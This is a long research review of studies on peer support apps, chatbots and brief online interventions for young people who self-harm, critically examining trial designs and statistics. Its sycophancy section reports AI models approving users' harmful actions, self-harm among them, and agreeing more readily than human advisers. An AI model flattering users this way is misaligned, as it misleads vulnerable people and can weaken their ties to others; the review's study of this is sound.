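*Use of a Mobile Peer Support App Among Young People* (Kruzan, Whitlock and colleagues, 2022) reports what the researchers believed was the first trial of online peer support for NSSI. They recruited 131 people aged 16 to 25 who had injured themselves in the past three months and more than six times in the past year. Nearly three quarters had injured themselves more than 50 times in their lives. The researchers excluded anyone with current suicidal thoughts or plans.

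The researchers randomly assigned 67 participants to use TalkLife and asked them to post or comment at least three times a week for eight weeks. The other 64 received a weekly email with factsheets about self-injury. The researchers surveyed both groups every week and again one and two months after the eight weeks ended, and participants could earn up to $90 for completing the surveys. Participants completed 6.5 of the eight weekly surveys on average, with little difference between the groups.

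| Outcome over the eight weeks | TalkLife | Factsheets | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of self-injury (0–7) | 1.30 | 1.62 | Yes |
| Thoughts of self-injury (1–100) | 42.7 | 46.4 | No |
| Difficulty resisting (1–7) | 3.31 | 3.42 | No |
| Importance of stopping (1–10) | 8.03 | 7.57 | No |
| Readiness to take steps to stop (1–10) | 6.96 | 6.42 | No |
| Confidence in taking those steps (1–10) | 6.28 | 5.67 | Yes |
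| Interest in therapy (1–5) | 2.93 | 2.94 | No |
| Sense of belonging (4–28) | 15.9 | 14.4 | Yes |

The first row shows scores on a scale, not a count of injuries. A score of 0 means no injuries in the past week, 1 means one, and 7 means more than 50. The groups differed by about a third of a step on this scale, though the published statistics imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing (0.06 steps) to 0.58 steps.

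In the trial, TalkLife users injured themselves less often, but their thoughts of self-injury were not detectably less frequent. In the earlier four-month study, by contrast, users had fewer such thoughts in weeks when they were more active on the app, but activity had no clear link to self-injury itself. The app may affect both slightly, but chance could also have produced either result. Neither of the trial's two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten main outcomes.

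Participants who posted more did not improve more. This counts slightly against the idea that posting itself helps, although reading or a sense of belonging could still help.

It is also unclear how long any benefit lasted. When the researchers analysed the two-month follow-up together with all eight weeks of the trial, the difference in self-injury was still significant, but the earlier weeks could account for most of that difference. The difference in confidence was no longer significant.

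TalkLife did not make people detectably more interested in therapy or more likely to talk to someone offline about self-injury. (The article's closing paragraph reports increases in both, but its results show none.) The trial therefore provides no evidence that the app led people towards other help or kept them away from it.

A more serious problem is that the groups differed at the start. The TalkLife group felt considerably more connected to other people and had much more favourable attitudes to professional help. The gap in attitudes was about one and a half standard deviations, which would almost never arise by chance in groups of this size. When the researchers compared self-injury, they adjusted for how often participants had injured themselves before, but not for how connected they felt. The TalkLife group may have done better partly because its members were less isolated to begin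 with.

### Why a small trial leaves room for benefit and harm

A trial of 131 people can easily miss a useful benefit. The results are compatible with TalkLife lowering thoughts of self-injury by about ten points out of 100 or raising them by about two. Both groups also completed weekly surveys, which may have helped, since some participants said the surveys made them notice how often they injured themselves. TalkLife might therefore have done better compared with no help at all.

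The trial could also have missed a rare but serious harm. If TalkLife caused a crisis in one user out of 50, there would be about a one in four chance that a group of 67 included no such case. If a single case occurred, researchers could not tell whether the app was responsible. The trial also excluded anyone who was currently suicidal, and these are the people most likely to have a crisis.

An average improvement can also hide people who got worse. In *Young Adults’ Perceptions of 2 Publicly Available Digital Resources for Self-injury*, Kruzan, Whitlock and colleagues (2023) analysed comments that 96 of the 131 participants wrote at the end of the study. Participants mentioned more benefits than harms overall, but the TalkLife group reported more harms than the factsheet group. Many TalkLife users felt less alone or were in a better mood. The reported harms included lower mood, self-injury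 that had not improved or had worsened, and finding it harder to reach out to anyone.

Some users thought the app would have suited them better earlier in their recovery.

Only 45 of the 67 people in the TalkLife group commented, compared with 51 of the 64 in the factsheet group. If people who disliked the app were less likely to comment, the comments make it look better than it was.

### Warm and plain chatbots

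Kim and colleagues tested two styles of chatbot on 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. They showed each person two written conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In both, the student ends up planning to speak to the group.

The "relational" chatbot talks like a loyal friend and says "I've got your back no matter what happens". The "transparent" one is polite and informative, and says "AI doesn't experience feelings". The adolescents chose the chatbot they preferred for themselves, and the parents chose one for their child.

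| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Among the adolescents, 27 wanted neither, compared with 35 who preferred the transparent one. About 60% of all the adolescents, including those who were unsure or wanted neither, chose the relational chatbot.

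Parents were twice as likely as adolescents to choose the transparent chatbot, but more than half of the parents still preferred the relational one. Some were thinking of a child who felt lonely or judged by classmates. Several adolescents liked the transparent chatbot's honesty.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot out of five. The relational one scored higher than the transparent one for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and trustworthiness (3.95 against 3.64). It also seemed more human to them (4.03 against 3.30), as theories of anthropomorphism would predict.

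Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in helpfulness and conclude that adolescents considered the two styles similarly helpful. But the relational chatbot's average was higher for helpfulness too (4.29 against 3.88), and this gap was larger than the significant gap in trust. The statistical models for the two measures adjusted for different characteristics, which may explain why only the smaller gap was significant. It is safer to conclude that adolescents found both chatbots fairly helpful than that they found them equally helpful.

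### Who preferred the relational chatbot

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their friendships were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not clearly poorer than those of the group that preferred the transparent one. Parents' ratings of depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

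The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot seem to have had ordinary levels of anxiety, although Kim and colleagues describe them as especially vulnerable. They averaged 51.3 on a scale where the average for young people is 50 and most score between 40 and 60. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average, at 44.9, but there were only about 35 of them, so a few adolescents could have shifted that figure noticeably.

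The relational group averaged 46.6 on a similar scale for family relationships, slightly below the norm, and the transparent group averaged 51.9. The results are consistent with social compensation theory, but most adolescents preferred the warmer chatbot, including many who were doing well, so a company could not use this preference to identify lonely users.

Boys gave the relational chatbot slightly higher ratings than girls did, including for emotional closeness. Most participants in research on self-harm forums have been female, so the teenagers who grow attached to a warm chatbot may not be the ones who would have joined a forum.

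The experiment's main limitation is that the adolescents didn't talk to the chatbot themselves. They read how it answered someone else about a school project, once, during a survey that took about 15 minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether a 15-year-old who has just written that she wants to hurt herself would find "I've got your back" comforting or hollow, or whether she would be attached to the chatbot or tired of it by the twentieth night. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly show emotional reliance.

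The two chatbots differ in style as well as in honesty about being AI. The transparent one talks about what "many students" feel and what research shows, and it sounds rather like a leaflet. The relational one offers praise and promises. Adolescents may have disliked the stiffness rather than the reminder, so the experiment provides little evidence about mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human. A chatbot could be warm and still admit that it has no feelings, but Kim and colleagues did not test that combination.

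### Human replies and AI replies

*The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (Young, Jawara and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which young people rated human and AI replies to messages from someone seeking help, without being told who or what had written each one. Participants preferred the AI's replies on subjects such as relationships and physical health, but preferred the human reply when the message was about suicidal thoughts.

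The AI replies came from a model that is now several generations old, so the preference may not hold today. But the problem the researchers identified is still relevant. According to the University of Michigan, where Young worked, an AI is right to be honest about the limits of its help, but it needs to word this carefully when someone has disclosed something sensitive. A girl who has just told a chatbot about self-harm could take a blunt disclaimer as a rejection.

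Blind ratings compare only the words. In real life, people usually know whether they are writing to a person, and this may matter more over time than the quality of any one reply. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, talked to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

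Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot helped no more than keeping the journal. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, had expected the chatbot to help about as much as texting another student.

Of these trials, this one comes closest to comparing a peer with a chatbot directly, and its result is consistent with the greater sense of belonging in the TalkLife trial. But the students in each pair had just started at the same university, so they had plenty in common and perhaps hoped to make a real friend. A stranger on a self-harm forum may live in another country and be in a worse state than the person writing to them. Knowing that texting a fellow student is better for loneliness is also of little use to a teenager who would never tell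 one about self-harm.

### What happens when a chatbot agrees

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. When people asked for everyday advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers did.

The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, in 20 categories that included self-harm. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models approved of the action 47% of the time on average. That figure covers all the categories, so it does not show how often the models approved of self-harm. A typical model clearly took a side in only about 1,400 replies, and companies have released many newer models since.

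The researchers then tested how agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 American adults discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot sided with half of them and disapproved of what the others had done. Those it sided with felt more strongly that they had been right and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

People also rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher when it agreed with them, and they trusted it more. The title calls this "dependence", but the experiment measured an intention after a single conversation, and people can intend to use something again without depending on it. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism.

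In another experiment, the researchers also varied the tone of the replies. A warm tone did not change how much agreement affected people's judgement of the quarrel. If the same is true of teenagers, making a chatbot sound less friendly, as in Kim's transparent version, would not protect them if it still agreed too readily. Labelling replies as AI did not reduce the effect either, although people trusted the labelled replies less.

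### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer than Cheng's experiments did and included the neutral chatbot they lacked. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship, neglecting sleep or coping with problems in unhealthy ways.

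People generally still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7 against 5.70). They did not spend less time with others, and their mood was no better or worse. These are small effects from three weeks' use of a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot with a memory might have stronger effects.

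Dropout was fairly low, at about 16% of people assigned a chatbot and 10% of those without one. The effects were not concentrated among people with few close relationships, contrary to what one might expect from social compensation theory, though lonely people might still seek out an agreeable chatbot more often.

A shorter experiment in the same article is more relevant to disclosure. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough than people who had talked to the neutral one. They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort. Both differences were small, but they suggest how a comforting chat could make a teenager less likely to tell her mother about a problem, even if the chatbot never discouraged her from doing so. The researchers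 did not check whether participants later talked to the friend, partner or relative.

Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they did not find its advice more useful than people who preferred another style found that style's advice. Offering users a choice of styles would therefore probably do little to reduce sycophancy.

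### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on regular chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voice versions, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

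The study's measure of emotional dependence, which covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, is close to part of what reliance means. People who spent longer on ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, after adjusting for their starting levels.

The researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Participants decided how long to continue after the first five minutes, and someone whose month was going badly might have talked for longer because of it. The study therefore cannot show whether heavy use harmed participants or whether those already struggling used the chatbot more, although this result is often taken as evidence of harm.

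The factors the researchers did randomise had small effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who talked about anything they liked. This suggests that talking about oneself does not necessarily lead to reliance. But a typical personal prompt was to reflect on what one is grateful for, which is very different from telling a chatbot about self-harm.

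After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. That adjustment makes the comparison less reliable. Being assigned to voice also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for an effect of the assignment may leave the groups different in other ways.

People disclosed more about themselves when typing than when speaking. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, especially when other people are nearby. That privacy would presumably matter even more to a teenager whose parents are in the next room.

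Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether using it for a month was better or worse than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Together, these experiments make it fairly clear that how a chatbot talks affects how close people feel to it and whether they want to return. They do not show that a warm or agreeable chatbot makes people rely on it. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's preferences shifted slightly towards the chatbot, but they saw other people as much as before.

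*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a small trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, a habit may form differently in people who choose a companion for themselves.

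Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, set out to combine the randomised trials of chatbots in adolescents and young adults to see whether they relieve distress and encourage healthy behaviour. A chatbot could do both and still leave a teenager with nobody else to turn to, so trials meant to study reliance need to measure it directly.

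A decisive trial would enroll teenagers who already confide in a chatbot, including some who self-harm. It would be unethical to give a distressed 15-year-old a chatbot designed to flatter her. But a company could randomly assign existing users to its current version or to one that disagrees more readily and suggests talking to particular people in the user's life. Both versions would need the same crisis safeguards, and independent researchers would need the power to stop the trial early. OpenAI took part in the four-week study, which suggests that companies can cooperate on such research.

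The trial would also need more than two versions to separate warmth from agreement, since Kim's relational style combined friendliness with praise and promises. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, in graded steps over 20 daily sessions. A similar design could help show whether moderate warmth comforts teenagers without making the chatbot hard to give up.

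Besides asking teenagers whether they feel dependent, researchers would need to record whom the teenagers told the last time they felt desperate, how they coped during a planned week without the chatbot, and whether they had self-harmed. Researchers would have to collect these answers outside the chatbot to include teenagers who stop using it.

Keeping people in a long trial would be difficult. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study of Character.AI users, only 439 of 1,182 participants (37.1%) completed a second survey about a year later. If 5% of teenagers came to rely on the current version of a chatbot and another version halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 teenagers in each group at the end to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If it lost participants at the same rate as that study, it would have to start with about 2,400 in each group.

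## Experiments on interrupting self-harm online

When a teenager searches for self-harm on a social network or writes about it in an app, the platform usually shows a helpline number. Several research teams have tested whether a short exercise at that moment does more than the number alone. Much of this work was done on Koko, a service that offers peer support and self-help exercises through messaging apps and social networks. Robert Morris, who co-founded Koko, is an author of three of the studies below.

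### Asking people why they would not use a crisis service

In 2017, Koko users could post about something troubling them, and other users would help them see it differently. Software checked each post for signs that the writer was at risk of serious harm, and moderators reviewed the uncertain cases. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied the 1,580 people whose posts showed such signs over about six weeks. Among those who agreed they were in crisis, about half named suicidal thoughts as their main concern and a fifth named self-injury.

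All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. Koko had already assigned them at random to one of two versions of the app. In one version, 805 people simply carried on. In the other, Koko asked 775 people how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of reasons for not using them and could pick more than one:

- They just wanted to chat (53.1%).
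- They didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%).
- Their thoughts were too intense (30.7%).
- They didn't trust professionals (19.7%).
- They didn't have a phone (13.7%).

Tapping a reason brought up a reply of two or three sentences. Someone who feared a visit from the police, for example, could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Jaroszewski and colleagues left out another common reason, that people felt they were not in danger and could manage alone. The researchers could not know whether this was mistaken, and contradicting it might have put people off.

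Five hours later, Koko sent everyone a message asking whether they had tried any of the services. Responses typically came about 11 hours after people saw the list. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the exercise group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others. That is 91 more people using a crisis service for every 1,000 people like them, though the published counts are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 15 to about 170.

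Most people did not answer the follow-up message. If none of those who didn't answer used a service, the figures would be 205 and 161 per 1,000, a difference of 44. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but 91 may be too optimistic, because people who answer may also be more open to other suggestions.

Of the people who had told Koko that it had misread their post and that they were not in crisis, about 41% nonetheless later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues think that some of them had played down their distress. Some may instead have reported using a service when they had only opened a link.

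It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked. Only the exercise group had to say how likely they were to use a service, and that question alone might prompt someone to consider using one. People who looked at more of the replies were no more likely to use a service.

### Two later trials with different results

In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (2023), Cohen, Dobias and colleagues tested a one-minute exercise with people social networks had referred to Koko as possibly in crisis. The comparison group received the number of the US crisis line, 988.

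Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen further in the exercise group. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, so the average person in that group improved more than about 64% of the comparison group. The result comes from only about 155 people, and the true difference could be close to zero or twice as large.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) applied the idea from the Koko trial to the website of the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. Visitors to the site can take an anonymous test of how severe their suicidal thoughts are. The researchers randomised 1,222 volunteers aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts but did not expect to contact the helpline. Nearly half of those who finished were 16 to 24.

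Everyone in the Dutch trial chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The exercise group then read a message about that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The comparison group read general advice. At the end, participants could click either "exit" or "helpline".

| Trial | Comparison group received | Outcome | Exercise | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
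| Jaroszewski and colleagues | A list of crisis services | Reported using a crisis service | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | The 988 number | Reported using the resources offered | 78.0% | 38.6% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | General advice | Clicked the link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |

The result in the second row is remarkably large for a one-minute exercise. But the two groups received different responses, and phoning a stranger takes more courage than many other ways of getting help. If the exercise also offered easier options, part of the gap would come from those options rather than from greater willingness to seek help.

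The Dutch trial used the most reliable outcome, because the researchers recorded clicks instead of relying on people's reports. It found no benefit. The exercise group did rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (0.22 points on a five-point scale), but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did. More than a third of the randomised participants left before the end.

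The Koko exercise might have worked when the Dutch one did not because the trials' control groups differed. In the first Koko trial, only the exercise group had to think about what was stopping them. In the Dutch trial both groups did, and about a third of each clicked the link. Normally, fewer than a tenth of people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. If being asked is what helps, the tailored message would add little. But the Dutch participants had volunteered for a study, and the last page gave them only two buttons, so they may not be comparable with ordinary visitors.

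The reasons people gave also differed. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was that people thought their problems were not serious enough. A few encouraging sentences may not change that judgment, whereas a fact can correct a mistaken belief about the police.

None of these trials measured whether people harmed themselves less. Contacting a helpline also may not lead to further care. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of callers to the US crisis line in which 44% of those referred to mental health care used it.

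### Single-session programmes

Some researchers have tried to help within the session instead of sending people elsewhere. Project SAVE is an online programme for teenagers who self-harm, particularly those who do so out of self-hatred. It explains how acting differently can change feelings, presents accounts from other teenagers, suggests other ways to cope and asks users to write advice for someone else.

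*An online, single-session intervention for adolescent self-injurious thoughts and behaviors* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 565 adolescents, 15 years old on average, who had recently self-injured without suicidal intent. Half were offered the 30-minute programme and the rest an online supportive therapy programme of the same length. ANZCTR, the trial registry for Australia and New Zealand, describes a comparison programme of this type called "Share your Feelings", which encourages people to express their feelings.

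| When | Outcome | Project SAVE against the comparison programme |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | Self-hatred | Lower, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Straight afterwards | Desire to stop self-injury | Stronger, by 0.25 standard deviations |
| Straight afterwards | Expected likelihood of future self-injury | No significant difference |
| Three months later | Frequency of self-injury | No significant difference |
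| Three months later | Frequency of suicidal ideation | No significant difference |

The programme therefore changed how teenagers felt that day, but there is no sign that it changed their behaviour over the next three months. The two favourable results were also exploratory, whereas the researchers had registered the other three outcomes in advance.

The programme may still have helped. The comparison group also spent half an hour on something supportive, so both groups might have done better than teenagers who received nothing. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

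A single session can have longer effects on other problems. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) cites a trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a programme about taking up meaningful activities reduced depressive symptoms three months later. Self-harm may be harder to change because it often brings quick relief, and people would have to remember the alternatives at the moment they want that relief.

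Dobias and colleagues tried to offer the help closer to that moment. When Tumblr users searched for any of more than 1,300 mental health terms, they saw crisis resources and received a message from Koko's chatbot. Those who disclosed self-harm got a list of crisis lines and a link to an eight-minute version of Project SAVE.

People started the short version 2,961 times and finished it 1,652 times (56%). Among teenagers who finished, average self-hatred fell from 5.69 to 5.07 on a seven-point scale. Their desire to stop self-harming rose from 2.63 to 2.97 on a five-point scale. One user wrote that the course had calmed them during a breakdown when they were thinking of hurting themselves.

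These changes are weaker evidence than the trial's results because there was no comparison group. People look for help when they feel especially bad, and many would feel a little better eight minutes later anyway. The averages also exclude everyone who quit, including anyone who did so because the course upset them.

Many people quit the course at pages that asked them to write something. One user said the course focused on self-hatred, whereas they self-harmed because their circumstances were overwhelming. Only 27 of the 1,194 teenagers who finished described themselves as male, so the study provides almost no information about boys.

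Researchers are now developing four narrower programmes, described in a separate ANZCTR entry. Each is aimed at a single process that may lead to self-harm. One teaches people to manage strong emotions by looking at a situation differently.

### Teaching young people how to talk about self-harm

The #chatsafe guidelines are for young people who post about suicide or self-harm, or who see such posts and wonder whether to reply. Australian researchers wrote the first version in 2018, and it covered only suicide. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) added self-harm, online communities, livestreams and advice for influencers.

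Robinson and colleagues drew up 427 possible recommendations from published sources and from discussions with young people, policymakers and social media companies. They then asked 29 professionals and 74 young people, most of whom had experienced self-harm or suicidal thoughts, which ones belonged in the guidelines. The final version contains 191 items. This method shows which advice informed people agree on, but it doesn't test whether following that advice prevents harm.

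*Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response* (La Sala et al., 2023) tested #chatsafe posts with young people who had recently been exposed to a suicide or suicide attempt. The pilot study recorded no harmful effects. Most participants became more confident that they could respond safely to posts about suicide. Intention to respond rose less, and it fell for a third of participants.

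A weaker intention to respond may be a good result. The 18-year-old in the interviews by Thorn and colleagues, who lost sleep over a stranger's messages, might have benefited from learning that someone else could take over. But if everyone becomes more cautious, a frightened teenager may wait longer for an answer.

The early studies had no control groups, so the researchers designed a randomised trial. *Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention on Young People’s Ability* describes a plan to recruit 400 people aged 16 to 25 and measure how safely and confidently they communicate about suicide online. ANZCTR's *Testing the impact of the #chatsafe social media intervention* specifies 24 pieces of content over eight weeks. *Improving safe communication about suicide for young people on social media* describes a Dutch trial of similar size. As of December 2026, neither trial's results appear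 to have been published.

### Hopeful and hopeless messages

Another approach is to change the messages people read in a community. In the small YouTube experiment that Brennan and colleagues reviewed, hopeful messages improved attitudes to recovery, but this improvement may not last or affect self-harm.

The review *Community-based mental health interventions for reducing youth suicidal thoughts and behaviours* describes a related Austrian study by Braun and others. Adolescents made videos in which a young person with suicidal thoughts looks for help, and the researchers followed up with viewers after four weeks. These videos are closer to what a teenager might find on a video platform, but watching a prepared video is different from getting a reply to her own post.

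No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the replies that young people receive when they write about self-harm. Sending hopeless replies to distressed teenagers would be unethical, but researchers could compare two supportive replies, such as sympathy alone and sympathy followed by a question about what might help tonight. That would directly test whether comfort that does not mention alternatives helps to make self-harm seem ordinary.

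### AI help for the person who replies

AI could also help members of a community answer one another. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that can draft a reply to someone's post or suggest changes to a reply the user has already written. Users decide which changes to accept. An earlier tool, HAILEY, gives peer supporters feedback on empathy while they write.

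The researchers asked 15 American adults, mostly aged 19 to 24, to answer four or five real posts each in an imitation of Reddit. Eight of them usually read mental health communities without replying, which they said was because they felt uncomfortable writing supportive messages. Participants found that PeerPen made replying easier and gave them more confidence.

The helpers rated their own finished replies at about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy, whichever PeerPen function they had used. For practical guidance, replies that they revised with PeerPen scored higher (4.24) than those it drafted (3.82). But the study didn't compare these with unaided replies, and nobody in distress received any of the messages. It shows that helpers liked the tool, but not that the tool helps the people they write to.

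PeerPen may not solve the main problem that keeps people on self-harm forums from replying. In the British survey described earlier, people most often held back because they lacked the emotional capacity to deal with the material. An AI draft saves them from having to find the words, but they still have to read the post and may worry afterwards about the person who wrote it.

The models behind PeerPen learned partly from votes in a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts. Votes show which replies readers liked, and readers might like a reply that comforts them by treating self-harm as routine. A model trained on these votes could therefore learn harmful ways of responding as well as kind ones. In earlier tests, people preferred PeerPen's revised replies to the originals 82% of the time, but people might also prefer a harmful reply because it is comforting.

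Participants also worried that if members knew such tools were available, they might start to doubt replies that people had written entirely by themselves. Thorn's interviewees already wondered whether strangers online really cared.

Replies written entirely by a model can also break a community's rules. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to generate replies to posts in Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use. About 35% of the replies gave directive advice, which those communities discourage, and 40% offered support that did not match what the person needed. GPT-4 is an old model and self-harm communities have different norms, so these percentages may not apply there, but both problems are worth checking for.

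### What a chatbot could copy

| Intervention | A chatbot could copy | It would still need | Tested with teenagers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral with questions about barriers | The questions and the replies, with facts that are correct for the user's country | Someone to answer the helpline | Unclear on Koko, which recorded no ages in the first trial; the Dutch trial included people from 16 |
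| Project SAVE | The explanations and coping exercises | Real teenagers' accounts, and someone to read the user's advice | Yes, in a randomised trial |
| #chatsafe | Checking a draft post against the guidelines | Other people to read the post and respond | The planned trials include people from 16 |
| Hopeful messages | Hopeful wording | A person who has actually recovered | Adolescents made the Austrian videos |
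| AI help for peer supporters | Drafting and revising | A supporter who chooses what to send | No |

Koko's helper was a simple chatbot that followed a script and offered buttons, so everyone who chose the same reason got the same reply. A chatbot built on a large language model could respond to reasons that aren't on a menu, such as a girl's fear that the helpline's number will show up on her mother's phone bill. It could also get the facts wrong or agree with her that calling is a bad idea.

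Current chatbots rarely ask users why they refuse help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) simulated users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help. The chatbots kept urging these users to get help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2.0% of those replies.

The most common reason Koko users gave, that they just wanted to chat, may be harder to overcome when a teenager enjoys talking to the chatbot. Koko users could chat with other people on the service. A teenager who only wants to talk to an AI confidant can do so all night, and she may feel that she has already found help.

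No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a barrier exercise inside a general-purpose or companion chatbot. If the effect were the same as in the first Koko trial, researchers would need follow-up answers from about 470 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Judging by OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis each week, they could find enough participants. Getting consent would be harder, particularly from teenagers who have told nobody else. Koko relied on users' acceptance of its terms, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not settled how much people should know about experiments of this kind.

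## How restrictions and teen safeguards have worked in practice

Social media companies restricted self-harm content several years before AI companies added protections for teenagers. In early 2019, after Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about her death, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm, and other platforms tightened their rules the same year. The platforms removed or blurred some posts, put warnings on others, limited searches and told users where to find help. Researchers have not fully evaluated these measures.

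### What users say about the 2019 restrictions

In spring 2022, Amanda Marchant and colleagues at Swansea University surveyed people with experience of self-harm about the changes. Their article, *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, appeared in August 2026. They recruited 5,294 people aged 16 and over through social media and a register of research volunteers. Of these, 95.1% had self-harmed and only 4.4% were men or boys. The average age was just under 19.

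Those who answered were about evenly split on whether the restrictions made social media safer (49.8% said they did). About a third (34.9%) had noticed a change in what they saw, and 9.9% had changed what they posted. Nearly four in five (79.4%) thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated, which must include many of those who said the restrictions made social media safer.

Many of these respondents were poorly placed to compare social media before and after 2019. Most were 16 or 17 when they took the survey, so they had been about 13 or 14 when the rules changed. But more than two thirds (68.8%) first saw self-harm content between the ages of 11 and 14, and 17.4% saw it at ten or younger.

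Their accounts suggest that the platforms had a problem to solve. Most (82.9%) had seen self-harm content they had not searched for. About a third (34.9%) said that seeing or sharing it worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved it, and 52.8% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. About three quarters of those who had self-harmed said they had used the same method as something they had seen, or a very similar one. This figure and the similar share who reported more severe self-harm could both be too high if people who had been badly affected were more likely to volunteer.

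### Warnings that most people click through

According to Marchant and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Victoria Bridgland and others concluded that warnings about content rarely lead people to avoid it and do not change how they react to it emotionally. The experiments it combined were not specifically about self-harm.

The survey results support the same conclusion. Of the respondents, 64.3% said they would be very likely to open a blurred post with a generic warning, and another 27.2% said they would be likely to.

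A warning that named self-harm would make 36.5% of respondents more likely to open the post and 35.0% less likely. The 64.3% is not comparable with the 15.1% that the article's abstract gives for specific warnings, because the 15.1% counts only people who said a specific warning would make them "much more likely" to open the post. Presenting the two figures together makes specific warnings look far more effective.

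A specific warning therefore seems to help people who want to avoid self-harm content, but to attract about as many others. One interviewee said they scrolled past posts with such warnings to avoid setting themselves back. The people whom warnings attract may be those most at risk, since TalkLife users opened more posts with warnings in weeks when they had a stronger intention to self-harm.

Most respondents (87.8%) wanted more control over what they saw. Interviewees suggested filters for particular subjects, or hiding such content unless a user chose to see it. With a filter, people wouldn't have to decide whether to look each time a post appears, but they would have to turn it on while feeling well enough to want it.

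### Removed posts and banned hashtags

The survey also asked people about having their own posts censored or removed.

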